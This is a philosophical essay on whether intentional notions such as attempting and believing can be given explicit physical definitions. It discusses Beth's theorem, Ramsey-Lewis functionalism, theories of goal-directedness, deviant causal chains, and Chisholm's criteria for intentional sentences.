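The supposition is a form of supervenience, so in this case supervenience implies explicit definability. Padoa's method relies on the converse, that P cannot be defined if two cases differ only on P. By Beth's theorem, two such cases always exist if there is no definition. Van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, traces uses of the theorem in fields from the philosophy of science to metaphysics.

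The counter game in which taking the last counter wins is a small example. Let Mxy mean that a legal move leads from position x to position y. A position is winning for the player whose turn it is if some move leads to a position that is not winning for the opponent:

Win(x) ↔ ∃y (Mxy ∧ ¬Win(y)).

This is not an explicit definition, because "Win" occurs on both sides. But if the theory also includes the statement that no play lasts more than four moves, then the moves determine which positions are winning. A definition must therefore exist, and one is

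Win(x) ↔ ∃y (Mxy ∧ ∀z (Myz → ∃u (Mzu ∧ ¬∃v Muv))).

In words, the player can make a move such that, whatever the opponent's reply, the player's next move can leave the opponent with no legal move. A heap of four satisfies this formula, and a heap of three does not.

Beth's theorem puts no limit on the length of φ, which could run to a billion pages. So the fact that nobody has found a physical definition of "believing" is weak evidence that there isn't one.

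Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Wilson Thompson discussed Beth's theorem in 1975 but still held that physical facts could determine all the others without defining them. They argued that the theorem concerns *all* the models of a first-order theory, and not all of these are scientific possibilities. Any such theory that includes ordinary arithmetic has models with extra "numbers" that come after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is reasonable to exclude these models when we ask what could happen in the world, but then the theorem no longer applies. Hellman and Thompson based an example of determination without definition on a theorem of Alfred Tarski. Every sentence of arithmetic can be given a code number. The facts about adding and multiplying determine which sentences are true, and so which numbers are codes of truths, but Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly those numbers.

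The same point holds for a variant of the counter game in which the heap can be any finite size, each player must take exactly one counter, and taking the last one wins. The player to move wins if the number of counters is odd. The moves determine this, but no first-order formula about moves alone picks out the winning positions for heaps of every size. A formula with a fixed number of quantifiers can describe only a limited stretch of the game, so it can't distinguish odd from even in a large enough heap. This doesn't contradict Beth's theorem, because a first-order theory that allows plays of every finite length can't rule out endless ones, and along an endless line of positions, "winning" could apply to either the odd-numbered positions or the even-numbered ones.

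Hellman and Thompson were right that determination does not guarantee a definition. But their examples depend on how much mathematics a definition may use. If a definition may use sets, "winning" is easy to define even for heaps of any size. A position is winning if it belongs to a set W that contains exactly those positions from which some move leads outside W. In a game that always ends, there is only one such set. Similarly, set theory can define the truths of arithmetic, and the physical vocabulary includes all of mathematics. Tarski's result still applies to any language one chooses, because each language has a new concept that it can't define. But nobody has shown that attempting or believing is such a concept.

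Other philosophers have used Beth's theorem against functionalism, the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of its functional role. Bealer (1978) was the first to argue that functionalism is inconsistent. Functionalists deny that mental terms can be defined by physiology or behaviour, but also think that the right psychological theory settles what those terms apply to. According to this argument, Beth's theorem rules out holding both views.

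Griffin (2024), in *Is Functionalism Inconsistent?*, replies that the argument relies on two different senses of "definable". The argument also fails for logics that are not compact, in which a conclusion can follow from infinitely many premises without following from any finite number of them. This is a good reply, because functionalists usually deny both that each mental kind corresponds to a single physical kind and that dispositions to behave are enough for having a mind. They don't deny that mental terms can be defined by describing a network of internal states, and most of them are trying to define mental terms that way.

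### Defining "threat" and "defence" together

The definition of "winning" in terms of W states that a set with certain features exists and then specifies which positions belong to it. Lewis used the same technique for mental terms in 1972, building on Frank Ramsey's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains that mental terms need to be defined together because the effects of a belief depend on the person's desires, and vice versa. For example, someone who believes that it will rain may leave the umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. This is a problem for behaviourists, who had tried to define each mental state separately by what a person in that state is disposed to do.

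In chess, the rules are enough to define when there is a threat on the board. It is harder to define what it is for a program to *register* a threat and to move *in order to* meet it. Here is a small theory of a program p:

1. An attack on p's queen causes p to register a threat.
2. Registering a threat causes p to prepare a defence.
3. Preparing a defence causes p to make a move that ends the attack.

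Now replace "registering a threat" with the variable X and "preparing a defence" with Y. Let R(X, Y) stand for the result: an attack on p's queen causes p to be in X, being in X causes p to be in Y, and being in Y causes p to make a move that ends the attack. The claim that there are states related in this way is the theory's "Ramsey sentence", ∃X∃Y R(X, Y). The definitions follow from it:

- p registers a threat if and only if ∃X∃Y (R(X, Y) and p is in X).
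- p prepares a defence if and only if ∃X∃Y (R(X, Y) and p is in Y).

Neither definition contains the word "threat" or "defence", so the definitions are not circular, although the original theory explained each term partly through the other. They also don't mention any particular hardware, so nobody has to list the physical states that could play each role.

This theory is too small, however. A program could choose every move by looking it up in a vast table, first copying the position into memory and then finding the right entry. If the queen is under attack, having copied that position can play the role of X and having found the entry can play the role of Y. By these definitions the program registers threats, though nothing in it corresponds to the opponent's next move. Functionalists also require that only one set of states in each individual fits the theory, but here many successive states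 between the attack and the move would fit.

We can fix this by adding to the theory. For example, it could say that before each move p considers several lines of play, and that considering one in which the opponent takes the queen causes p to register a threat. "Considering" is a new term, so it needs its own variable, which stands for a function that assigns a state of p to each line of play. A program that searches ahead goes through a series of such states, but a program that uses the table doesn't. A realistic theory would have many more clauses and variables. Block distinguishes functionalists who take their theory from common sense, such as Lewis, from those who expect scientific psychology to supply it, such as Fodor. For a chess program, the engineers who wrote it could supply most of the theory.

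The variables remove only the terms for internal states. "Cause" remains, but it is topic-neutral. "Queen" and "attack" also remain, but these are mathematical terms, provided we can say which physical states correspond to which positions. "Making a move" is harder to remove.

### Describing inputs and outputs

The philosopher David Armstrong, in a passage Block quotes, warned that defining mental states by the behaviour they cause would be circular if "behaviour" already implied a mind. He concluded that the word must refer to merely physical movements of the body. But a definition of registering a threat that refers to pushing a piece of wood leaves out programs that play by email. A definition that refers to making a move covers every case, but the reductionist still has to define what it is to act within the rules of a game.

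The vending machine has the same problem. A nickel is a metal disc about 21 millimetres across that weighs five grams. If the definition of S2 mentions such discs, a worthless slug of the same size and weight counts as an input, but a foreign coin of equal value does not. If the definition instead mentions a payment of five cents, it contains the concept of money, which was Fodor's main example of a concept with no corresponding physical kind.

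Block calls a theory of mind "chauvinist" if it implies that systems with minds have none, and "liberal" if it attributes minds to systems without them. He argues that no version of functionalism avoids both faults. If a functionalist theory defines inputs as light entering the left eye and outputs as movements of the left big toe, it excludes creatures without eyes or toes. Defining them as signals in neurons excludes creatures without neurons. One could replace the inputs and outputs with variables too, but then almost anything with enough parts would satisfy the definition. Max Newman made the same kind of objection to Russell's purely structural account of physics.

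Liberalism, the attribution of mental states to things that lack them, is a danger even if the inputs and outputs are physical. Suppose our theory of pain is that skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Block points out that we could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two internal states with these causes and effects, but no pain. A richer theory would exclude this machine, but Block also imagines a harder case, a body like yours with a crowd of little men in its head. Each man follows one rule, such as pressing button 191 and changing the card on the wall from G to M if the card shows G and light 17 is on. Together the rules make up a complete table of how you work. A functionalist who accepts the table seems committed to saying that this body has your mental states.

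One reply is to give separate definitions for different kinds of system, such as one definition of pain for humans and another for octopuses, or one definition of registering a threat for each kind of chess computer. Kim favoured "local" reductions of this sort, and each could describe its inputs and outputs physically. But we would still want to know why these are all definitions of *pain*. If the answer is that the states play the same role in each case, we need a description of that role that doesn't depend on the kind of body, which is what was missing.

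A more promising reply describes inputs and outputs by their connections with things outside the system. An input would be any event in p that carries information, in Dretske's sense, about the position on the board, and an output would be any event in p that changes the position. This covers every way of entering a move without requiring a list. It also helps with memory. Block notes that a newly created cell-for-cell duplicate of you would not remember your bar mitzvah, because it never had one. A role that includes past events could explain this difference between you and the duplicate, but no description of what is in its head could.

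For chess, this reply only moves the difficulty, because an arrangement of wood or pixels is a position in a game only if people treat it as one. But a caged animal's inputs and outputs don't depend on such a convention. Its inputs carry information about the bars, its outputs move its body against them, and physics can describe both. So the problem of inputs and outputs is less serious for "attempting to escape" than for "making a move".

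Functionalists can also accept some of the results that Block calls liberal. It is hard to believe that little men pressing buttons could together have your toothache, but much easier to believe that they could together register a threat to a queen, even if none of them can play chess. No single part of a chess computer can play chess either. The objection is therefore stronger against functional definitions of feelings than against functional definitions of intentional concepts that don't involve feeling.

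### Which grades of reduction survive

Multiple realisation is a good reason to reject the claim that each intentional kind is identical to a single kind of brain state or circuit. It is compatible with token physicalism, which Fodor accepts. It is also compatible with Kim's view that an intentional property is identical to a vast disjunction of physical ones, but philosophers disagree about whether such a disjunction is a genuine property. The Ramsey-Lewis method supports realisation because it shows what a physical state must do to realise the registering of a threat.

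Explicit definition is still possible, but it depends on facts that logic can't settle. In *Functionalism Fit for Physics*, Knox and Wallace (2023) call functionalism that defines states by their causal roles a "defeasible reductive hypothesis". For example, if nothing in a program has the causal role that defines registering a threat, the program does not register threats, however well it plays. In *Kim's Functionalism*, David (1997) says that Kim came to think functionalism was the best option for reductionists, and adds that some functionalists will object to being called reductionists. But if a functional definition states necessary and sufficient conditions using only causes, mathematics and physically described inputs and outputs, it is an explicit definition in physical terms, whatever its defenders call it.

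## Attempting: feedback, selection and intention

"Attempting" is harder to define physically than "melting" because the attempted outcome may never occur. An animal can attempt to escape without escaping, whereas ice can't melt without turning into water.

Five cases are useful for testing a definition of attempting: a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, a thermostat keeping a room at 20 degrees, a homing missile flying through a sky with no target in it, a cat waiting at a mousehole with no mouse inside, and a person trying to open a locked door. Hardly anyone would say the marble is attempting something, and the person clearly is. People disagree about the thermostat and the missile, so a definition could reasonably include or exclude them.

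### Signals from the goal

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed a definition for animals and machines alike. They set aside passive behaviour, in which the object doesn't supply the energy, as when someone throws a stone. They called active behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague. It also brings in an interpreter, which a physical definition can't do. Their narrower notion of "teleological" behaviour avoids this by relying on negative feedback:

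The behaviour of a system S is directed at a goal G if and only if signals from G control S's output in a way that reduces the difference between S's state and G.

Suppose a machine is turning to face a light, and at each step it corrects its direction by c times its error. An error of e becomes (1 − c)e. If c is 0.5, an error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If c is 2.5, the machine overshoots, and the error goes from 8 to −12, then 18, then −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, overshoot in a similar way. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. This is a problem for their definition, because the patient is certainly trying to drink even though the feedback is increasing the error.

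The definition includes the thermostat but excludes the marble, because gravity supplies the marble's energy. It also excludes a clock, because a clock's movement, though orderly and designed for a purpose, approaches no final condition. A torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship counts as purposeful.

The missile and the cat are harder cases, because no signals can come from a target or a mouse that isn't there. The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the definition on many grounds in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* and, later in 1950, in a rejoinder to Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply. One of his objections was that people look for things that don't exist, which is Brentano's puzzle about the fountain of youth applied to behaviour. Israel Scheffler raised the same objection in 1959.

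"Signals from the goal" is not quite right even for the thermostat, because when a room is at 15 degrees, there is no 20-degree room to send signals. The thermostat compares the present temperature with a setting, which is a physical part of the device. So a reductionist could say that an internal setting determines the goal, whether or not the goal exists. But for the cat, the setting would have to be something in its brain that stands for a mouse. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, objects that it is hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally contain representations of their goals. "Stands for" is also an intentional term, so a reductionist would have to define it in physical terms too.

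### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel defined goal-directedness by a pattern of behaviour and did not require signals from the goal. In Tugby's summary, a system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, that would otherwise prevent the outcome. The definition is then:

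S's behaviour is directed at G if and only if it is plastic and persistent with respect to G.

In *Teleology*, Tugby sets out Nagel's more formal version, which describes a system by the states of its parts. Suppose a room loses one kilowatt of heat through its walls while a heater supplies one kilowatt, so the temperature stays at 20 degrees. We can write this state as (1, 1). If the weather turns colder and the loss rises to two kilowatts, the state becomes (2, 1), and the room will cool unless something else changes. Nagel calls this a "primary variation", a change in one part that would by itself take the system out of its goal state, G. The room is "directively organised" towards 20 degrees if the other parts then change so that it returns to G. Here, the heater's output would rise to two kilowatts, giving (2, 2).

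The marble also seems to satisfy this definition. Wherever it starts in the bowl, it rolls to the bottom, and if someone pushes it up the side, it rolls back. Tugby credits Taylor with a similar example, a pendulum that returns to its lowest point after a gust of wind. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring the parts' states to be independent of one another. Given the laws of physics, the marble's height in the bowl determines the force that pulls it back. But the heat loss does not by itself determine how much heat the heater supplies, because someone could unplug the heater.

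This requirement is less clear than it looks, because the heater's output does depend on the room's temperature while the thermostat is connected. If we may imagine the heater unplugged, it is unclear why we may not imagine the bowl removed too. Tugby suggests accepting that the marble is goal-directed, but less so than a missile. Nagel had already held that directive organisation comes in degrees, depending on the range of disturbances a system can overcome. Computer scientists have since proposed numerical measures of goal-directedness.

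Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea also count the marble as goal-directed. *An externalist teleology* (Babcock and McShea, 2021) argues that goal-directed things are persistent and plastic because they lie inside a larger physical structure, or "field", that can redirect them wherever they go. A torpedo moves within the sound spreading from a ship, and a bacterium within the chemical gradient around its food. If a current pushes the torpedo off course, it can still steer by the sound. The torpedo's motors and electronics are necessary, but they contain no information about where the ship is.

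In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) measure how goal-directed a system is by how many levels of such structure it has. A ball in a bowl has one, the gravitational field it moves in, and no relevant levels inside it. A dung beetle that uses the Milky Way to roll its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile has many levels of its own. A mechanical watch isn't goal-directed, because nothing corrects it when it runs slow, but a watch that gets the time from a phone is.

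This theory is thoroughly physical, but it is not a definition. Babcock and McShea call persistence and plasticity "hallmarks" of goal-directed systems and say explicitly that they aren't offering necessary and sufficient conditions. Their theory also explains success better than failure. A guided missile in an empty sky has no field from a target to guide it, yet it still differs from a missile with no guidance system.

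### Goals that nothing reaches

The obvious way to deal with failure is to define goals by what *would* happen. The cat is trying to catch a mouse if it would chase and catch one that came out of the hole. The missile is seeking a target if it would turn towards one that appeared. These definitions mention no aims or desires, so they would suit a reductionist.

Tugby argues that defining goals by what a system would do in other circumstances runs into the same counterexamples as defining dispositions, such as being fragile or soluble, that way. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power the instant anything touches it. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Similarly, suppose a cat's goal is to catch a mouse, but as soon as one appeared, the cat's owner would offer the cat salmon and it would forget the mouse. Lowell Nissen gave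 the example of a person who is trying to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating.

To repair the analysis of dispositions, David Lewis asked what would happen if the object kept the internal property responsible for the disposition. This deals with the salmon and the intimidating lock, because in both cases something inside the cat or person changes, but it doesn't deal with outside interference. Tugby imagines a bird of prey that is trying to kill its victims but only ever wounds them, because strange shadows disorient it. Even if its internal properties stayed the same, it would still only wound them. Adding "if nothing prevented it from reaching its goal" doesn't help if that covers anything that stops the outcome, because the definition then requires only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it, which is true of every outcome.

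Tugby concludes that reductionists should take seriously the idea that goal-directedness is an irreducible power of certain systems. But the parallel with dispositions can also support the reductionists. Nobody has a flawless definition of "soluble" in terms of what would happen to a substance in a liquid, yet chemists use the word without implying anything mental. If "soluble" still counts as physical vocabulary, the salmon and shadow cases give us no special reason to exclude "goal-directed".

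Scheffler's objection about multiple goals is more serious. The cat at the mousehole would chase a mouse if one appeared, but it would also go to a bowl of cream if one appeared, and its behaviour would be persistent in either case. Yet it is waiting for a mouse and not for cream. The difference seems to lie in why the cat is at the hole, which we cannot learn from any list of what it would do next.

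### Behaviour that occurs because it works

Larry Wright put this "why" into the definition. In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), he proposed that S does B for the sake of G if and only if:

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G.

The second condition refers to a tendency that the behaviour already has, so it doesn't require a future mouse to cause the present crouching. If crouching at holes had never led to a mouse, this cat would not have learned to do it, or its ancestors would not have passed the habit on. Crouching at holes doesn't tend to produce cream, so cream isn't the goal. The account still applies when the hole is empty, because the tendency belongs to crouching at holes in general and can fail on a particular occasion.

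The marble fails the second condition. It rolls because of the slope under it, and it would roll the same way even if no marble had ever reached the bottom of a slope. The thermostat and the missile meet the condition, but only because engineers built them to behave in ways that tend to produce certain results. Their goals therefore derive from what the engineers believed and wanted.

Nagel's definition and Wright's disagree when a design goes wrong. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon could be organised so that it kills innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. By Nagel's definition, killing those people is the weapon's goal, because it pursues them persistently. By Wright's, it isn't, because their deaths are not why the weapon behaves as it does. Nagel's answer seems right for someone running from the weapon, who needs to know what it will steer towards, and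 Wright's for an engineer investigating the accident, who needs to know what the weapon was for.

Wright's conditions are too weak. Mark Bedau described a stick that floats down a stream, catches on a rock and creates a backwash that pins it there. Being pinned keeps the stick creating the backwash, so it creates the backwash partly because doing so tends to keep it pinned. But it isn't *trying* to stay there. A reductionist can exclude the stick by requiring that the "because" refer to a history of learning or natural selection, in which behaviour that worked replaced behaviour that didn't. For inherited behaviour, the goal is then close to a selected function, which some philosophers also use to explain meaning. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* instead bases goals on an organism's present self-maintenance.

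With this restriction, Wright's definition is a good physical account of much animal behaviour. It works less well for people, who often try things with no history of success. Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to square the circle, that is, to construct a square of the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible. None of Hobbes's drawings tended to produce such a square, so his behaviour fails even the first condition. The natural correction is to say that he drew his figures because he *believed* they would solve the problem. Likewise, the person at the locked door may be using a hairpin for the first time because of something she has read. In both cases, a belief connects the goal to the behaviour.

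### Intentions as causes

A person who attempts something in the full sense has the aim in mind. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the aim explains the behaviour by causing it. Suppose a woman rattles a locked door. She wants her coat, which is inside, and she also wants to annoy the neighbours. Either desire, together with her beliefs, would make sense of the rattling, but perhaps she is doing it only for the coat. Davidson's explanation is that the desire for the coat caused the rattling and the other desire didn't. This gives a simple definition:

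A person attempts to bring about G by doing B if and only if an intention to bring about G causes B.

Davidson himself found the difficulty with such definitions. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), he described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement that satisfied the desire, but he did not let go intentionally, or even attempt to. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

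Deviance can also occur after the movement. Davidson discussed a would-be murderer whose shot misses but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man certainly attempted to kill, so the only question is whether he killed intentionally. A common answer is that he did not, because the death must come about roughly as the agent planned. The climber's case is harder because nothing goes wrong outside his body.

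The obvious response is to require that the intention cause the movement *in the right way*, but the right way is hard to specify. A list of nerve pathways fails for the same reason as a list of the hardware that can run a chess program. Ruling out nervousness would wrongly exclude a nervous person who opens a door on purpose. Defining the right way as "the way that intentions cause intentional actions" is circular. Davidson despaired of spelling out the condition.

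Later philosophers have been more hopeful. Myles Brand and Alfred Mele required the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. The climber had a wish and a belief, but perhaps he never formed the intention to let go *now*, and if he did, his nervousness came between that intention and the movement of his hands. This explains the example well. However, some events in the nerves and muscles always come between an intention and a movement, so we still need to specify which of them count as part of carrying out the intention.

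Christopher Peacocke required in 1979 that the details of the movement depend on the details of the intention. Someone who intentionally opens her left hand slowly would have opened it fast, or opened her right hand, if she had intended that instead. The trembling of the climber's hands does not depend on his thoughts in this way. Like the experiment of changing the number stored by the counter-game program, this test uses only causal terms. It has awkward cases, such as one person reading another's intentions from a brain scanner and moving the other's arm to match. The movement would depend on the intention in every detail, but it is doubtful whose action it would be. Peacocke excluded causal chains that run through another person's intentions, though a prosthetic arm that detected the intentions and moved to match would raise no such doubt.

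Harry Frankfurt emphasised guidance. In 1978 he compared an agent to a driver who is coasting downhill and content with the car's speed and direction. The driver may never touch the controls but is ready to, so the car is still under his guidance. Similarly, a person opening a door would push harder if it stuck. By contrast, the climber's nervousness would not have made him free the rope if it had snagged on his glove. John Bishop later combined guidance of this kind with sensitivity to the content of the intention.

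This is essentially negative feedback, with the intention as the setting. Babcock and McShea describe intentions similarly, as lasting states that surround quicker thoughts and correct them when they stray. McShea and Babcock give the example of a man walking to the post office who stops to chat with a neighbour and is chased off the pavement by a dog, but returns to his route because he still wants to post his letter. They think a desire may literally be a field of activity in the brain, though they concede that there is no positive evidence for this yet.

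Guidance can't always involve actual correction. Rosenblueth and colleagues noted that a snake strikes too fast for signals from its eyes to change the movement once it has started, and the same is true of a person snapping their fingers. For such movements, the definition has to mention what the agent would have done if there had been time, or at the next attempt. It will then face strange cases like the salmon and the shadows, but these are difficulties about dispositions in general. The best repairs use causes, dependence and correction, all of which a reductionist may mention, so deviant chains are not a strong reason to think that attempting can't be defined physically. Only the word "intention" in the definition still needs a physical account.

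### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe suggested that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. She did not look for a special cause. If we ask the woman why she is rattling the door, she may answer "To get my coat" or "For no particular reason", and either way she accepts the question. She rejects it if she says "I didn't know I was doing that" or says that the movement was involuntary. The climber would also reject it, because he could truthfully reply that he didn't let go and that his hands gave way.

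Some answers to "Why?" give a cause but not a reason for acting. Someone asked why he knocked a cup off the table might say, "I saw a face at the window and it made me jump." Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe themselves. Someone who learns from a mirror that she is tapping her foot was not tapping it intentionally.

Her best-known example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the water, and the man knows it. "Moving his arm up and down", "working the pump", "filling the cistern" and "poisoning the people in the house" may all describe one action. If he is pumping in order to kill them, the question "Why are you poisoning them?" applies. But he might move his arm in the same way and say that he doesn't care about the poison and is only doing his usual job for his pay. "Intentionally" is therefore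 intensional, since an action can be intentional under one description and not under another.

A physical definition that mentioned only the movement would therefore fail. One that also mentioned the man's internal states could still succeed, if those states differ between the two cases. Davidson would say that they must differ, because the desire for the deaths causes the pumping in one case and the desire for pay causes it in the other. A follower of Anscombe can reply that the difference lies in the order of means and ends, which the man could state. But he might lie or be mistaken, which raises the question of what makes a true answer true. Davidson can say that it is the desire that caused the pumping, and this is the best argument for his account.

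Anscombe's account has the advantage of having no deviant chains to exclude, but it isn't a reduction and wasn't meant to be. In the relevant sense, "Why?" asks for a reason for acting, and she pointed out that explaining this sense and explaining "reason for acting" are the same task. We also can't use the question as a practical test, because Anscombe accepted that animals have intentions, and a cat at a mousehole can't tell us what it is waiting for.

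### Which kinds of aim need belief and desire

"Steering towards" an outcome has a plausible physical definition in terms of persistence and plasticity. It comes in degrees and has unclear borders, but so do many useful physical terms. In this sense, a program for the counter game steers towards taking the last counter, because it changes its moves when someone changes the heap. A caged animal steers towards the outside of the cage if it tries one gap after another and stops when it is out.

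"Doing something because it has worked" also has a plausible physical definition, if the definition can mention a history of learning or selection. Such a definition can distinguish waiting for a mouse from waiting for cream, which a definition based on steering alone can't. Biologists who say that a bacterium seeks food could mean either kind of attempting and be speaking literally, though *Goal attributions in biology* also considers whether such statements are a human bias or a useful fiction.

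Neither notion covers Hobbes at his drawings, the woman with the hairpin or the man at the pump. What they are attempting depends on what they believe their movements will achieve and which result they want. The same is true of playing to win in the ordinary sense. A father who lets his daughter win may steer the game as reliably as a program does, but his play counts as trying to lose only because he believes that taking the last counter wins. A physical definition of attempting in this sense therefore requires a physical definition of believing.

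## Believing: why reports of thought resist translation

The woman rattling the locked door believes her coat is inside, and that belief explains the rattling just as well if she left the coat on a train. A physical definition of believing therefore has to cover false beliefs, and many philosophers have thought that no physical definition can. They argue mainly from the sentences people use to report beliefs, which follow different logical rules from most sentences about stones or storms.

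### Brentano's thesis and Chisholm's criteria

Brentano's thesis is that every mental phenomenon is intentional, meaning directed at an object, and that no physical phenomenon is. In *Materialism and the Logical Structure of Intentionality*, Bealer separates two claims that are now called Brentano's thesis. The first is that all and only mental phenomena are intentional. The second is that no purely physical phenomenon is intentional. A physicalist can accept the first and reject the second by holding that mental phenomena are physical.

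Brentano may never have meant to attack materialism. Moran (1996), in *Brentano's Thesis*, argues that Brentano used "physical phenomena" to mean features of conscious experience, such as a colour as it appears to someone, and that the anti-materialist reading comes mainly from Chisholm.

Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), turned the thesis into a claim about language. He called a simple sentence intentional if it meets any of three criteria:

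1. *The object need not exist.* Neither "Diogenes looked for an honest man" nor its denial implies that there are honest men, or that there are none. By contrast, "Diogenes sits in his tub" implies that there is a tub.
2. *The proposition need not be true.* Neither "James believes there are tigers in India" nor its denial settles whether there are tigers in India. By contrast, "he succeeded in visiting India" implies that he visited it.
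3. *Terms for the same thing are not interchangeable.* In 1944 most Americans knew that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but they did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

The third criterion is intensionality with an s. It is needed to cover verbs like "know", which fail the second criterion because people can only know what is true.

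Chisholm's version of the thesis is that we never need intentional sentences to describe what isn't psychological, but that to describe believing or wanting we need either intentional sentences or special terms that have no use elsewhere. He includes special terms because a psychologist could avoid intentional sentences by inventing a term. Instead of saying that a man takes something to be a deer, the psychologist could say that the man's "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive", which meets none of the criteria for an intentional sentence. But nobody could explain "deer-inclusive" without mentioning what the man takes the thing to be.

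### Jones and his aunt

Several philosophers tried to define belief through the use of words. A. J. Ayer suggested that someone who believes in unicorns is disposed, among other things, to utter sentences with words that designate unicorns. "Designate" then needs a definition too. Carnap proposed, roughly, that a word applies for a given speaker to whatever meets the conditions under which that speaker is willing to use it. Chisholm replied with the case of Karl, a German speaker who mistakes a fox for a dog. Karl answers yes to the question "Hund?", so by Carnap's definition his word for dogs covers the fox. Counting only what Karl says more often than not doesn't help, because if this is the only fox he ever meets, his word "Fuchs" will fail to cover it. The definition would work if it mentioned what Karl believes the animal to be, but belief is what Ayer wanted to define.

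Others began with signs, and one theory held that a bell is a sign of food to a dog if it affects the dog as food would. If sharing *some* effect with food were enough, any stimulus would be a sign of food, because every stimulus causes activity in the nerves. But if the bell had to share *all* of food's effects, the dog would have to try to eat it. Hans Reichenbach's definition of taking something to be a dog had a similar problem. He required a bodily state that the person is in whenever a dog stimulates her senses, but being alive is such a state. When he required all the neural properties that a dog's presence must produce, his definition implied that nobody could look at a dog and fail to recognise it.

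Chisholm thought that expecting was the most promising case. The proposal he considered was:

S expects E if and only if S is in a bodily state that would be fulfilled if and only if E occurred, or disrupted if and only if E did not occur.

"Fulfilled" might mean reinforced, and "disrupted" might mean shocked or surprised, and physiologists could perhaps describe both. But the definition fails in several ways when applied to Jones, who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. Each repair brings back an intentional term.

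| What goes wrong | Repair | Term that returns |
|---|---|---|
| Jones meets his aunt but takes her for a stranger, so nothing is fulfilled | He must recognise her | "perceive" or "take" |
| He meets her at the railway station but thinks he is at the bus terminal, so he is surprised | He must know where he is | "believe" |
| His visit is short and he isn't concerned about her, so he feels nothing either way | He must look for her | "look for" |
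| He looks for her, but satisfies a more pressing desire instead | He must have no stronger desire | "want" |

These failures support a narrower conclusion than Chisholm's. They show that nobody can define "expect" by itself, because what people expect affects their reactions only in combination with what they perceive, want and believe. Functionalists agree, and Lewis's method of defining mental terms together allows the theory of expecting to use the word "want".

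People can believe indefinitely many things, so a theory of Jones's beliefs would need a function that matches his bodily states with everything he might believe. A reductionist would have to explain in physical terms why one such function is right and another wrong. Chisholm didn't claim to have proved that this can't be done. He allowed that a dog's expecting food might have a physiological definition, and held only that Brentano's thesis is reasonable until someone extends such a definition to human belief.

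### Sentences about glass, planets and shoes

Sentences about purely physical things can also meet the criteria. In *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, Chisholm (1952) conceded this for "The roof is vulnerable to future hurricanes", which doesn't imply that there will be any hurricanes. He thought such sentences were harmless because they can be translated, in this case as "If there should be future hurricanes, the roof would be damaged". But Martin's live wire is a counterexample to translations of this type. "The wire is liable to shock an intruder" meets the first criterion and has no perfect translation, even though wires don't have minds.

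In 1986 C. B. Martin and Karl Pfeifer argued that the usual marks of intentionality all apply to physical dispositions. Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, tested this claim by comparing "Joe wants to eat an apple" with "The pane of glass is liable to break". Neither event has to happen, yet one can describe each state only by mentioning the event it is directed at. Both events are also indeterminate, since Joe need not want an apple of any particular size and the glass isn't liable to break into any particular number of pieces. Place concluded that directedness is the mark of dispositions, whether mental or physical.

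For the third criterion, however, Place could not construct a convincing example in which exchanging terms for the same thing turned a truth about the glass into a falsehood. He suggested that belief reports behave this way because they quote what the believer said or would say. If Philip would say "Tully denounced Catiline", reporting that he believes Cicero denounced Catiline may misrepresent him, even though Tully was Cicero. Place supported this with the case of a dog that is pleased that Victor has returned. If Victor is the Bishop of Sodor and Man, then the dog is pleased that the Bishop of Sodor and Man has returned. The same inference could fail for a person, who might not know that Victor is a bishop.

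This explains the contrast between dogs and people well. But it can't be a complete reduction, because what Philip would say is evidence of his belief only if, unlike a parrot, he understands the words and means them.

Statements of law and statements of necessity also meet the third criterion, though they aren't about any mind. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, and the number of planets is eight, but it isn't necessary that the number of planets is greater than seven. Explanations can meet the criterion too. Suppose a tank exploded because it contained hydrogen, which happens to be the gas mentioned on page nine of the manual. It would be odd to say that the tank exploded because it contained the gas mentioned on page nine.

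Bealer found Chisholm's criteria deficient and proposed a stricter test. On his account, the basic relations of thought are contingent, can hold whether or not the thought is true, and distinguish even between claims that are true in exactly the same possible cases. For example, someone can believe that she has two shoes on without believing that the number of shoes she has on is the seventh root of 128. Necessity fails the test because any claim true in the same possible cases as a necessary truth is itself necessary. Explanations fail it because "the tank exploded because it contained hydrogen" implies that the tank did contain hydrogen. Bealer also has to exclude artificial relations that philosophers could invent to pass the test.

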